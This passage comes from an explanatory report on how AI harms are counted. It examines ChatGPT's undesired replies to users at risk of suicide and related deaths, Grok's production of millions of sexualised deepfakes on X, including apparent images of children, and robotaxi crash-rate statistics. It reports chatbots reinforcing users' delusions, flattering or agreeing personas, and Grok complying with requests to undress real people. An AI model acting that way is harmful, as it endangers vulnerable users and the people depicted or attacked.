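They used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate how many of those conversations went badly, putting the share of undesired replies at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total rose by about 70%, even though the annual rate fell from 60% to 33%, because the number of relevant conversations tripled.

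On the researchers' assumptions, there were more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024, but the yearly totals don't show how sharply the weekly number fell in the second half of 2025. It peaked at roughly 150,000 in July, just before the safer models arrived, and dropped to about 29,000 by December. That was slightly fewer than the 31,000 a week in January 2024, although chatbots had seven times as many American users by then. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

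The totals in the millions are much less certain than the direction of the trend. OpenAI built its test from conversations it chose because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Applying those rates to every conversation about suicide probably overstates the harm, perhaps by a lot. ABC7 News made a similar extrapolation when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The 9% appears to come from the same kind of test, in which the updated model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of hard cases.

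OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's guidelines, so an undesired reply is not necessarily harmful. For example, a reply that omits a helpline could fall short of the guidelines without encouraging suicide. The clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

The fall in the rate is better supported. In OpenAI's hard test, the share of undesired replies about suicide and self-harm fell from 23% with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 9% with the October version, a drop of about 61%. OpenAI separately estimated a 65% drop in real conversations. Both numbers come from OpenAI, but if the hard test exaggerates failures by a similar factor for both versions, the exaggeration largely cancels when they are compared.

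Applying ChatGPT's rates to every chatbot is a bolder assumption. As of May 2026, Google had not released an equivalent figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. Character.AI, where users talk to invented personas, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. Such platforms are popular with teenagers, and their personas tend to agree with the user. These platforms could have a much higher rate of harmful replies than ChatGPT, and a single average would hide the difference.

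The researchers rate their confidence as medium. They ran simulations assuming that each harm total could be off by a factor of two and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5. Use rose and harm per conversation fell in 58.6% of the simulations. In 31.6% the trend was too weak to classify, and in 9.8% harm per conversation rose as well.

### Four people or four million conversations

For the same question, the AIM yielded only three cases in 2025, with four people harmed, compared with one person in 2024. Most of the gap between four people and four million conversations exists because the two figures count different things. The AIM cases involve suicide, murder-suicide or physical self-harm, whereas the estimate counts replies, most of which presumably led to no injury that anyone could report.

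The AIID's count of harms rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, but nearly all of the increase came from two composite entries. One covers OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal ideation. The other covers an assessment of chatbot personas on several platforms that appeared to promote suicide, self-harm and other dangers.

Neither entry should add thousands to this count. Showing signs of suicidal thoughts is different from receiving a reply that encourages them, and a harmful persona is a product that may have had many users or none. Mengesha and colleagues describe the database counts as unrepresentative but "directionally consistent" with their main estimate. For the AIID, that agreement provides little support, because OpenAI's percentages went into the estimate and a news report about the same percentages inflated the AIID's count. The AIM's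 rise from one person to four is independent, but it is too small to be much evidence of a trend.

For most purposes, the four people and the four million conversations are better considered separately. The news cases show that serious injury and death occur in connection with chatbots, though not always that the chatbot caused them. The estimate gives a rough idea of how often chatbots reply badly to people at risk. Nobody has linked the two by measuring what share of bad replies lead to an injury.

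### People who cannot appear in a per-user rate

OpenAI's rates cover users worldwide, including many whom news archives miss because no English-language newspaper would report their troubles, although the company publishes no breakdown by country or age. But both the numerator and the denominator count only users, so the rates leave out any losses suffered by people who never used ChatGPT.

Bereaved relatives are the clearest example of people OpenAI's figures leave out. In August 2025 a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. ABC7 News describes the case as the first to accuse the company of wrongful death. Under OpenAI's measure, a user in his position would count once in any week in which the software detected explicit signs of suicidal intent. After his death he would no longer be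 an active user, so he would drop out of both the numerator and the denominator, and his parents would never have been included in either.

The rate also excludes people whom a user attacks. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. Her estate has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's paranoid beliefs and helped turn them against her. If OpenAI's software had detected possible psychosis in Soelberg's messages, he would have counted as one of the 0.07% of users, but Adams's death would not have changed the figure.

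News-based counts can include a kind of victim that the company's rate excludes by definition. One of the three AIM cases for 2025 may well be hers, since the set includes a murder-suicide and the three cases produced four victims.

The victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting fall outside the rate for the same reason. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in the British Columbia town, most of them at a school, before dying by suicide. OpenAI has confirmed that in June 2025 it banned an account belonging to the shooter for violent content and decided not to tell the police at the time. It says it had not seen evidence of a credible and imminent plan. Families have sued, alleging that the company knew enough to give a warning. OpenAI's account does not establish whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack or whether a warning would have prevented it.

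The October 2025 percentages would have been of little use in detecting this sort of danger, even among users, because their categories are psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional attachment. None of these specifically measures threats to other people. The estimate by Mengesha and colleagues also covers only conversations with users in the United States. It leaves out the people killed in Tumbler Ridge, both because they were not the users in question and because they were in Canada.

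To include such victims, a count would have to start from deaths and injuries instead of accounts. Police and coroners could record when chatbot conversations form part of the evidence in a case, and analysts could divide the total by the area's population. The total could then include Suzanne Adams. Investigators would still have to work out what the chatbot contributed, and in many cases they might never know.

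### Later figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on the chatbot, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. These figures measure time, which is at best indirect evidence of distress. A small group could be in serious trouble even if the average is low, and readers can't work out how many people "fewer than 2%" represents without knowing how many teenagers use ChatGPT.

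The company also reported that in nearly half of conversations with a reminder to take a break, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes of seeing it. Some of those chats would have ended that soon anyway, so without a comparison group that saw no reminder, it is hard to tell whether the reminders work.

For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an outside test published on the same day, testers working for the non-profit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The new accounts produced no alerts to parents. OpenAI replied that linked accounts and alerts can take hours to become active, so much of the testing might have finished too early. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough,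 and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. So few accounts can't establish how often alerts fail for real families, but they show a kind of failure that average minutes of use would not reveal.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published rates based on conversations rather than users. For a study of how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship, it drew a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from its free and Pro plans. It classed about 2.9% as "affective", meaning that people came with an emotional or psychological need, such as relationship advice, coaching or company. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, because it is a share of conversations about a wide range of personal matters, while OpenAI's is the share of users who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

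Tests allow comparison between companies because a researcher can give every model the same conversations. Transluce, an independent research group, did this in 2026 with 77 versions of models from eight developers, using 157 simulated users and more than 50,000 conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for the older GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This supports the view that replies have improved, without relying on a company's account of its own product. But Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult cases, so its percentages, like OpenAI's test results, don't measure the rate of harm among real users. Tests with simulated users also can't measure harm to users' families.

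Companies also publish totals of the accounts they ban, as Anthropic does in its regular transparency figures. These totals measure enforcement, so they can rise because more people misuse the product, detection improves, the company adopts stricter rules, or banned users keep opening new accounts, and they can fall if the company stops looking for misuse. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ban would add one to a total for 2025, whether or not anyone later died.

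A ban ends the conversations on a dangerous user's account, so it can also be the last thing a company records about that user. OpenAI has since made some bans trigger a warning. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* describes notifying parents when the company deactivates a linked teenage account over threats or acts of violence. The number of those notifications would be useful, but it would be a count of warnings rather than injuries, and only among families who had linked their accounts.

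### Regular and comparable publication

Several groups have asked for more information than OpenAI's occasional posts provide. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists facts that OpenAI had not disclosed, including how many families have linked accounts, how quickly alerts reach parents and how often the system fails to send one. It also asks how well OpenAI identifies teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, which affects the denominator of any rate for teenagers. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames the lack of knowledge largely on companies' deliberate secrecy. It also gives a later figure for weekly ChatGPT users, more than 900 million. If the share showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent had stayed at 0.15%, their number would have risen to 1.35 million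 a week, but there is no way to tell whether the share stayed the same.

Publishing on a fixed schedule would help only if the definitions stayed the same. When a company improves its detector, it could run the old and new versions on the same month of conversations and publish both results, so that readers could tell a change in users from a change in the software. Statisticians do something similar when they revise a price index. The study that epocrates summarises proposes tiered definitions for mental health conversations, which would let researchers report narrow and broad counts side by side. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used the same tiers and reported the share of users as well as the share of conversations, Mengesha and colleagues would no longer have to assume that every chatbot resembles ChatGPT.

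Better rates would still leave out people who are not users. For severe cases, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes compulsory disclosure modelled on American rules for cyberattacks, and a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. A company might then have to report a killing that its chatbot was suspected of contributing to, if the definition of a severe incident included harm to people who had never held an account.

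## Sexual deepfakes made with Grok

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and has built it into the social media platform X. Anyone can mention Grok's public account in a reply to a post, and Grok answers in the same thread. In late December 2025 xAI gave Grok the ability to edit photos, and users began telling it to undress the people in them, mostly women and sometimes children.

According to Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, making and spreading a sexual deepfake used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photo, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else. With Grok, X users could do all of this in a single public reply, often using a photo that the victim had posted herself.

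Demand surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. X then limited the feature to paying subscribers, and on 14 January said that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Those limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

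The people harmed were mostly not the people using Grok, as in most of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. In 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok, the user was replying to someone else's post, though this figure includes ordinary questions as well as requests for images. Some victims had used Grok themselves. Bouchaud found teenagers who had posted photos of themselves with harmless requests, after which other users asked for sexualised versions.

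### Scaling up from 20,000 images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 of children.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced in that period. According to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. Of those, 101 appeared to show children, or about 0.5% of the whole sample. CCDH applied both shares to its total of roughly 4.6 million images on X and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

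If the sample was random, the larger figure has a 95% margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or about 30,000 images. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images, and its range is about 19,000 to 28,000. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports the figure for children as one sexualised image every 41 seconds, which becomes one every 34 to 50 seconds with the margin of error included.

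Classification errors could matter more, and a bigger sample would not reduce them. If the analysis wrongly classed one image in a thousand as a sexualised image of a child, 20 of the 101 would be errors and the estimate would fall by about 4,600. Any sexualised images of children that it missed would raise the estimate. Nobody can determine an exact age from a synthetic image, so some errors in both directions are likely.

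The inclusion rule has the largest effect. CCDH classed an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. As Conger and colleagues describe it, the rule applies regardless of whether the person was real or had agreed to the picture, so Musk's bikini picture would presumably qualify.

Other writers have since made the estimate sound firmer than it is. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), the AIM's entry on the case, describes all 3 million as non-consensual. Most of them probably were, but the sample can't show that all were. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. A true figure of 19,000 would be appalling too,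 but 23,338 is the middle of a range, not a lower bound, and CCDH's rule is not a legal test of what counts as abuse material.

### The *New York Times* estimate

Conger and colleagues made a lower estimate, which they called conservative. They concluded that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. They took the total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and ran two AI models over 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women and the other judged whether an image was sexual. The journalists checked a selection by hand.

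Their sample was 26 times the size of CCDH's, but sampling error was small in both, so it cannot explain why CCDH's figure is 1.2 million higher. The two extra days that CCDH covered cannot explain it either, since Grok was posting only about 35,000 images a day before Musk's post. Part of the gap exists because their count, unlike CCDH's, was restricted to women. Bouchaud found people in minimal clothing in 53% of 20,000 Grok images, and 81% of those people presented as women. If the same proportion held for CCDH's images, about 2.4 million of its 3 million would show women, which would account for roughly half of the gap. The rest probably comes from their stricter idea of what is sexual. Bouchaud's numbers imply that 43% of images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the 41% in the *Times*.

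Estimates from other researchers vary even more. TechSpot reports Genevieve Oh's calculation that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the image stream it watched. CCDH's total averages 190 a minute, but Copyleaks counted only images it judged non-consensual, on one day near the start of the surge, and described its figure as conservative.

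A count of sexualised images also leaves out other kinds of humiliation. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that 66% of requests aimed at men were explicitly sexualised. Users often tried to demean men in other ways, such as by making them look infantile or dressing them as a "terrorist". Neither estimate includes a man whose colleagues saw a Grok image of him as a terrorist, though he may have lost as much as a man shown in a bikini.

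### Requests, requesters and people depicted

Fontana and colleagues made the most careful count, though it covers a later period, after X had introduced its limits. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still retrievable in 50,041.

A language model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had apparently asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One of the researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations the team could analyse. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured. The difference between these percentages reflects only doubt about consent, and both leave out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, perhaps because X or the user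 had removed them as abusive. If all of those conversations had contained sexual deepfakes, the share would have been 5.8%.

X's limits may have helped a lot, but comparing this 3% with CCDH's 65% can't show that, because the two studies counted different things. CCDH counted images that looked sexualised, regardless of who had asked for them or why, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person and a human check. Fontana and colleagues also have no data from before the limits and say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell.

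The 1,526 conversations give different totals depending on what is counted. They came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the conversations. They contained 1,822 depictions of a person, since some images showed two or more people. That is more than the number of victims, because the same person can appear repeatedly. The singer Billie Eilish and the actor Sydney Sweeney each appeared in 28 conversations.

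| What is counted | Total | Period | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images Grok posted | over 4.4 million | 31 Dec–8 Jan | Conger and colleagues |
| Sexualised images of women | 1.8 million | 31 Dec–8 Jan | Conger and colleagues |
| Sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million | 29 Dec–8 Jan | CCDH |
| Users who requested a sample of 20,000 images | 8,500 | 25 Dec–1 Jan | Bouchaud |
| Confirmed conversations in a sample of 50,041 | 1,526 | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Fontana and colleagues |
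| Users behind those conversations | 839 | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Fontana and colleagues |
| Depictions of a person in those conversations | 1,822 | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Fontana and colleagues |
| AIM entries for the 3 million images | 1 | 29 Dec–9 Jan | OECD |
| Different people depicted | unknown | | |

None of these studies estimates how many different people the images showed. Conger and colleagues mention Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that at its peak hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 videos each. At that ratio, 3 million images would show about 265,000 people. I wouldn't rely on the ratio, because only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed recognisable public figures, and ordinary people probably appear in fewer images each than celebrities do, which would make the number of people higher.

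Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7% of the depictions as showing private individuals, but the model that assigned these roles was right only 52% of the time. It often confused private individuals with people who make content for a living, and the human checkers also found the two hard to tell apart.

X is better placed than outsiders to count the people depicted, because it can see which photo each request started from. Fontana and colleagues applied for access to X's data in late 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms, and X refused. They collected the conversations through accounts set up for the purpose, which probably broke X's rules. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research on such images by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

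### Rates and the risk to a depicted person

Fontana and colleagues' 3% is a rate per conversation that produced an image, so more conversations producing harmless images would lower it without helping any victim. A rate per user measures the share of users who make sexual deepfakes, which matters to a platform deciding whom to ban.

In a hypothetical case, 100 users each request ten sexualised images. There could be one victim or 1,000, depending on whether the images all show the same woman or each show a different one, but the rates per user and per image would be identical. The risk to any particular woman depends on how many different people the users chose and how many people had a photo that someone could use. That second group includes people who have never had an account on X, since a user can attach any photo to a request.

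### Victims who never learn of the image

Some people quickly found out that Grok had been used to make sexualised images of them. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who replied to one such image of herself on 5 January and demanded its deletion. People are much less likely to find out if a stranger uploaded their photo, or if the image was made in Grok's app and shared privately. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation found that users of the app had generated sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Counts of public posts would not include those images.

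An image can also disappear before the person in it learns that it exists. By 15 January, 72 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were no longer public. Removal limits the harm, but it also makes the child's family less likely to find out what happened and researchers less likely to count it.

Complaints would therefore be a poor measure of the number of victims. Even people who know about an image have little reason to expect a complaint to get it removed. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test by Qiwei and others, in which X removed no images within three weeks when they were reported as non-consensual nudity, but quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement.

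Population surveys avoid some of these problems. Researchers ask a sample of people, whether or not they use a given platform, if anyone has made such an image of them. The answers cover private as well as public images, and the rate is calculated per person, so it is much closer to a person's risk than any figure from X could be. Mengesha and colleagues recommend such surveys for harms including non-consensual sexual deepfakes.

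The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in ten countries in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate imagery of them. It also reports that 15% of British adults have seen deepfake pornographic images. The second figure counts viewers, so it doesn't directly measure how many people the images depicted.

The 2.2% figure also has weaknesses. As with OpenAI's figures on distress, a few false positives could inflate so small a share, while some victims may answer no out of shame, which would lower it. The survey also can't show whether the images were made with Grok, since few respondents would know which tool somebody had used. The report came out only weeks after the surge on X, so the survey almost certainly predates the surge.

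Above all, a survey counts only victims who know about the images. If, hypothetically, one victim in three ever finds out, a survey result of 2.2% would correspond to a true share of 6.6%. The real proportion would be hard to measure by asking people. Researchers could instead start from a sample of images, identify the people in them and find out how many already knew. An ethics board might well refuse, because the researchers would have to run face recognition on sexual images made without consent and then tell some of the people in them for the first time.

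Surveys cannot question people who have died. Indicator reports that Grok put a bikini on an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom a US immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January. Her relatives are left to suffer from that picture, and a survey question about images "of you" would not capture the harm to them.

### X's response and the investigations

X said in January that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Its safety account said in a statement quoted in Politis' *'X' Rated* that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary. The statement gives no number of images, removals or suspensions. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson put the blame on users, telling reporters that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded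 it. X and xAI did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment.

Vergnolle examined the three risk assessments X had given regulators under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to publish one every year. None of them assessed Grok. Their sections on protecting minors mostly concern age checks and children's access to the platform, and one report rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Age checks can protect children who use X, but not children whose photos adults give to Grok.

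The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok's deployment on X on 26 January. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said that the risks "seem to have materialised". This was a reason for investigating, not a finding, and the case was still pending in early December.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had begun its own investigation two weeks earlier. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that in February Ofcom decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so the case concerns X as a platform. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no finding against the company. By then X had closed a gap that let some accounts see pornography without an age check.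 Ofcom said this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and the fix helps keep children from seeing pornography but does not protect the people in the pictures.

Grok may not have stopped producing such images either. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images on request, even when users said the person had not consented.

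An EU ban on AI tools that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) describes the ban as covering child sexual abuse material, as well as images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts or of sexually explicit acts, made without that person's consent. The ban is narrower than CCDH's rule and might not cover many of the 3 million images, such as those that only put an adult in swimwear. In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it.

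## Robotaxi crash statistics

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, usually with nobody at the wheel. If one hits a cyclist on an American street, its operator has to report the crash to the government, even if the taxi was empty and the cyclist has never used the service. US crash data therefore include non-users, whereas OpenAI's percentages cover only people who use ChatGPT. Waymo, a sister company of Google, also publishes how many miles its driverless cars travel, so anyone can calculate its crashes per mile.

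### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required named companies, but not individual drivers, to report crashes. The current version is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). In May 2026 it covered 106 companies, including carmakers, suppliers of driving software and fleet operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

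The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human stays fully engaged. A crash can qualify for reporting if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that its software handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

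Companies have five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital for treatment, if an airbag deployed, or if any vehicle involved struck a "vulnerable road user". That term covers anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, a wheelchair user, a cyclist or a motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. The order applies even if the injured person was outside the company's vehicle and that vehicle did not touch anyone. For example, when a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the car behind swerves into a cyclist, the operator must report the crash if the braking contributed to it or someone alleges that it did.

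A company must report a crash once it has notice of it. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not checked the facts. NHTSA can seek fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Most victims in the news archives are there because a journalist took an interest, but a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi can be counted without press coverage. Mengesha and colleagues put vehicle crash filings in their top tier of evidence, and describe the reporting laws for AI developers as much narrower.

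### Changes to the order since June 2025

Some people had speculated that the Trump administration would repeal the order, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. Instead, NHTSA amended the order, effective 16 June 2025, to make reporting easier. The amendment ended a one-day deadline for some crashes, monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and most duplicate reports of the same crash.

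The important change for crash counts was a threshold for minor damage. Operators report automated vehicles' less serious crashes monthly, and now generally only have to include those with expected damage of more than $1,000. They must still report a crash below that threshold if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved. But if another car bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, the operator no longer has to report it.

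Mengesha and colleagues found that crashes per million miles fell between 2024 and 2025. Part of the fall may be due to the new threshold, which narrowed what companies had to report in the second half of 2025. Crashes that put someone in hospital were reportable throughout, so they are a more reliable basis for comparing the two years.

The amendment also removed the zip code from the report form, which made it harder to see whose neighbourhoods the crashes happened in. Waymo notes that the field returned in September 2025. NHTSA is still correcting its crash data page because some companies reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse.

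NHTSA invited comments on its crash-reporting order in 2026 and received fourteen. It left the order unchanged, rejecting requests to add near misses and total miles driven. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. Companies must therefore report crashes, but federal law doesn't require them to publish the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. The order expires in 2028 unless NHTSA makes it a permanent regulation, as it plans to do.

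### How Waymo calculates its rate

Waymo bases its Safety Impact page on the reports it files under the order. The page's main measure is the number of crashes in which anyone was reportedly hurt, including people outside the car and regardless of who was at fault, divided by Waymo's "rider-only" miles, which are driven without a human driver.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

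By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its published figures imply about 183 injury crashes, so the calculation is:

183 crashes ÷ 271.3 million miles = 0.67 crashes per million miles

At the human benchmark rate of 3.77, people driving the same distance would have had about 1,024 such crashes. Waymo's rate is 82% lower, a difference of 841 crashes.

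A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, police across the United States recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company's record includes a crash each time one of its vehicles is in one, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

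Neither unit shows how many people were hurt. The federal form records only the worst injury in a crash, so a robotaxi that injured five people at a bus stop would add one to the count, the same as one that bruised a single passenger. The statistics include people outside the car but do not count them individually.

In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo restated its estimate of 841 avoided crashes as "at least 841 people" who avoided injury, assuming that each crash would have hurt at least one person. That assumption is reasonable, but "at least" is too strong because the 841 depends on an adjustment for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the estimate would be about 510. Waymo says that a national estimate of under-reporting may not fit the cities where it operates.

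### Results for people outside the car

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study from Waymo. They sorted crashes into eleven types, such as intersection, rear-end and pedestrian collisions, and compared each type with its own human benchmark. A single average could hide that the cars were poor at avoiding cyclists if they were excellent at avoiding other cars.

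Waymo's summary of the study reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. The newest figures, which cover nearly five times the distance, are similar.

| Injury crashes involving | Reduction at 56.7 million miles | Expected from human drivers over 271.3 million miles | Waymo's crashes over 271.3 million miles | Latest reduction |
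|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 92% | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 82% | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 82% | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The percentages are imprecise because there were few crashes. Accounting only for chance, the true reduction for motorcyclists could be anywhere from about 64% to 92%. Even a 64% reduction would be a big improvement for people who never chose to share the road with a robotaxi.

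Waymo has a smaller advantage over human drivers in rear-end collisions. Its vehicles were in 88 that involved injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers. These figures include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check using data on every company that files reports. It compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers, which requires no mileage data. If intersection crashes fall more steeply than crashes overall, they should make up a smaller share of the total. The paper finds that comparing shares and comparing rates per mile give results that agree in direction. Its method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash doubled.

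### How the benchmark and the severity threshold change the result

| Comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Any injury, no adjustment for unreported crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
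| Any injury, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Any injury, San Francisco cars against Phoenix drivers | 0.67 | 1.95 | 66% |

The last row is a deliberate mismatch. After Waymo's adjustments, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Comparing a San Francisco fleet with Phoenix drivers would make the fleet's advantage look much smaller, and the opposite mismatch would make a Phoenix fleet's advantage look larger. Waymo advises against using a national average for the same reason.

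The human benchmark can also change between releases. Waymo put it at 3.91 injury crashes per million miles in its figures to March 2026, and at 3.77 three months later. One likely reason is that the benchmark is weighted by where Waymo's cars drive, so it falls when they drive more in quieter places. Waymo's own rate fell from 0.71 to 0.67 over the same three months. Both of Waymo's rates are averages over all miles to date, so they would be slow to reflect a change, such as new software that made the cars more dangerous. By my calculation, the rate for the latest three months alone was roughly 0.5.

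Including milder crashes tends to shrink Waymo's advantage over human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with any injury but only 55% lower for crashes reported to the police. Minor crashes are also the hardest to compare, because human drivers often don't report them. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, about 41% of the Waymo collisions reported under the order changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph.

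Robotaxis compete with professional drivers, so ordinary motorists may be the wrong comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, using company data and mileage that Californian regulators collect. Its seven rates, for various human and automated fleets, range from 14.1 to 63.9 crashes per million miles. They are far higher than Waymo's injury rate, presumably because they include crashes that hurt nobody. At the time of the study, Waymo had reported only about a million miles in the driverless pilot, so the study is weak evidence about the present fleet. It also counts collisions with cyclists and scooter riders under "Multiple Vehicle Collision", which hides how many victims were not in cars.

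Waymo agrees that a comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers would be informative, but says no public data cover those drivers' crashes and mileage across enough types of outcomes.

### Objections to Waymo's figures

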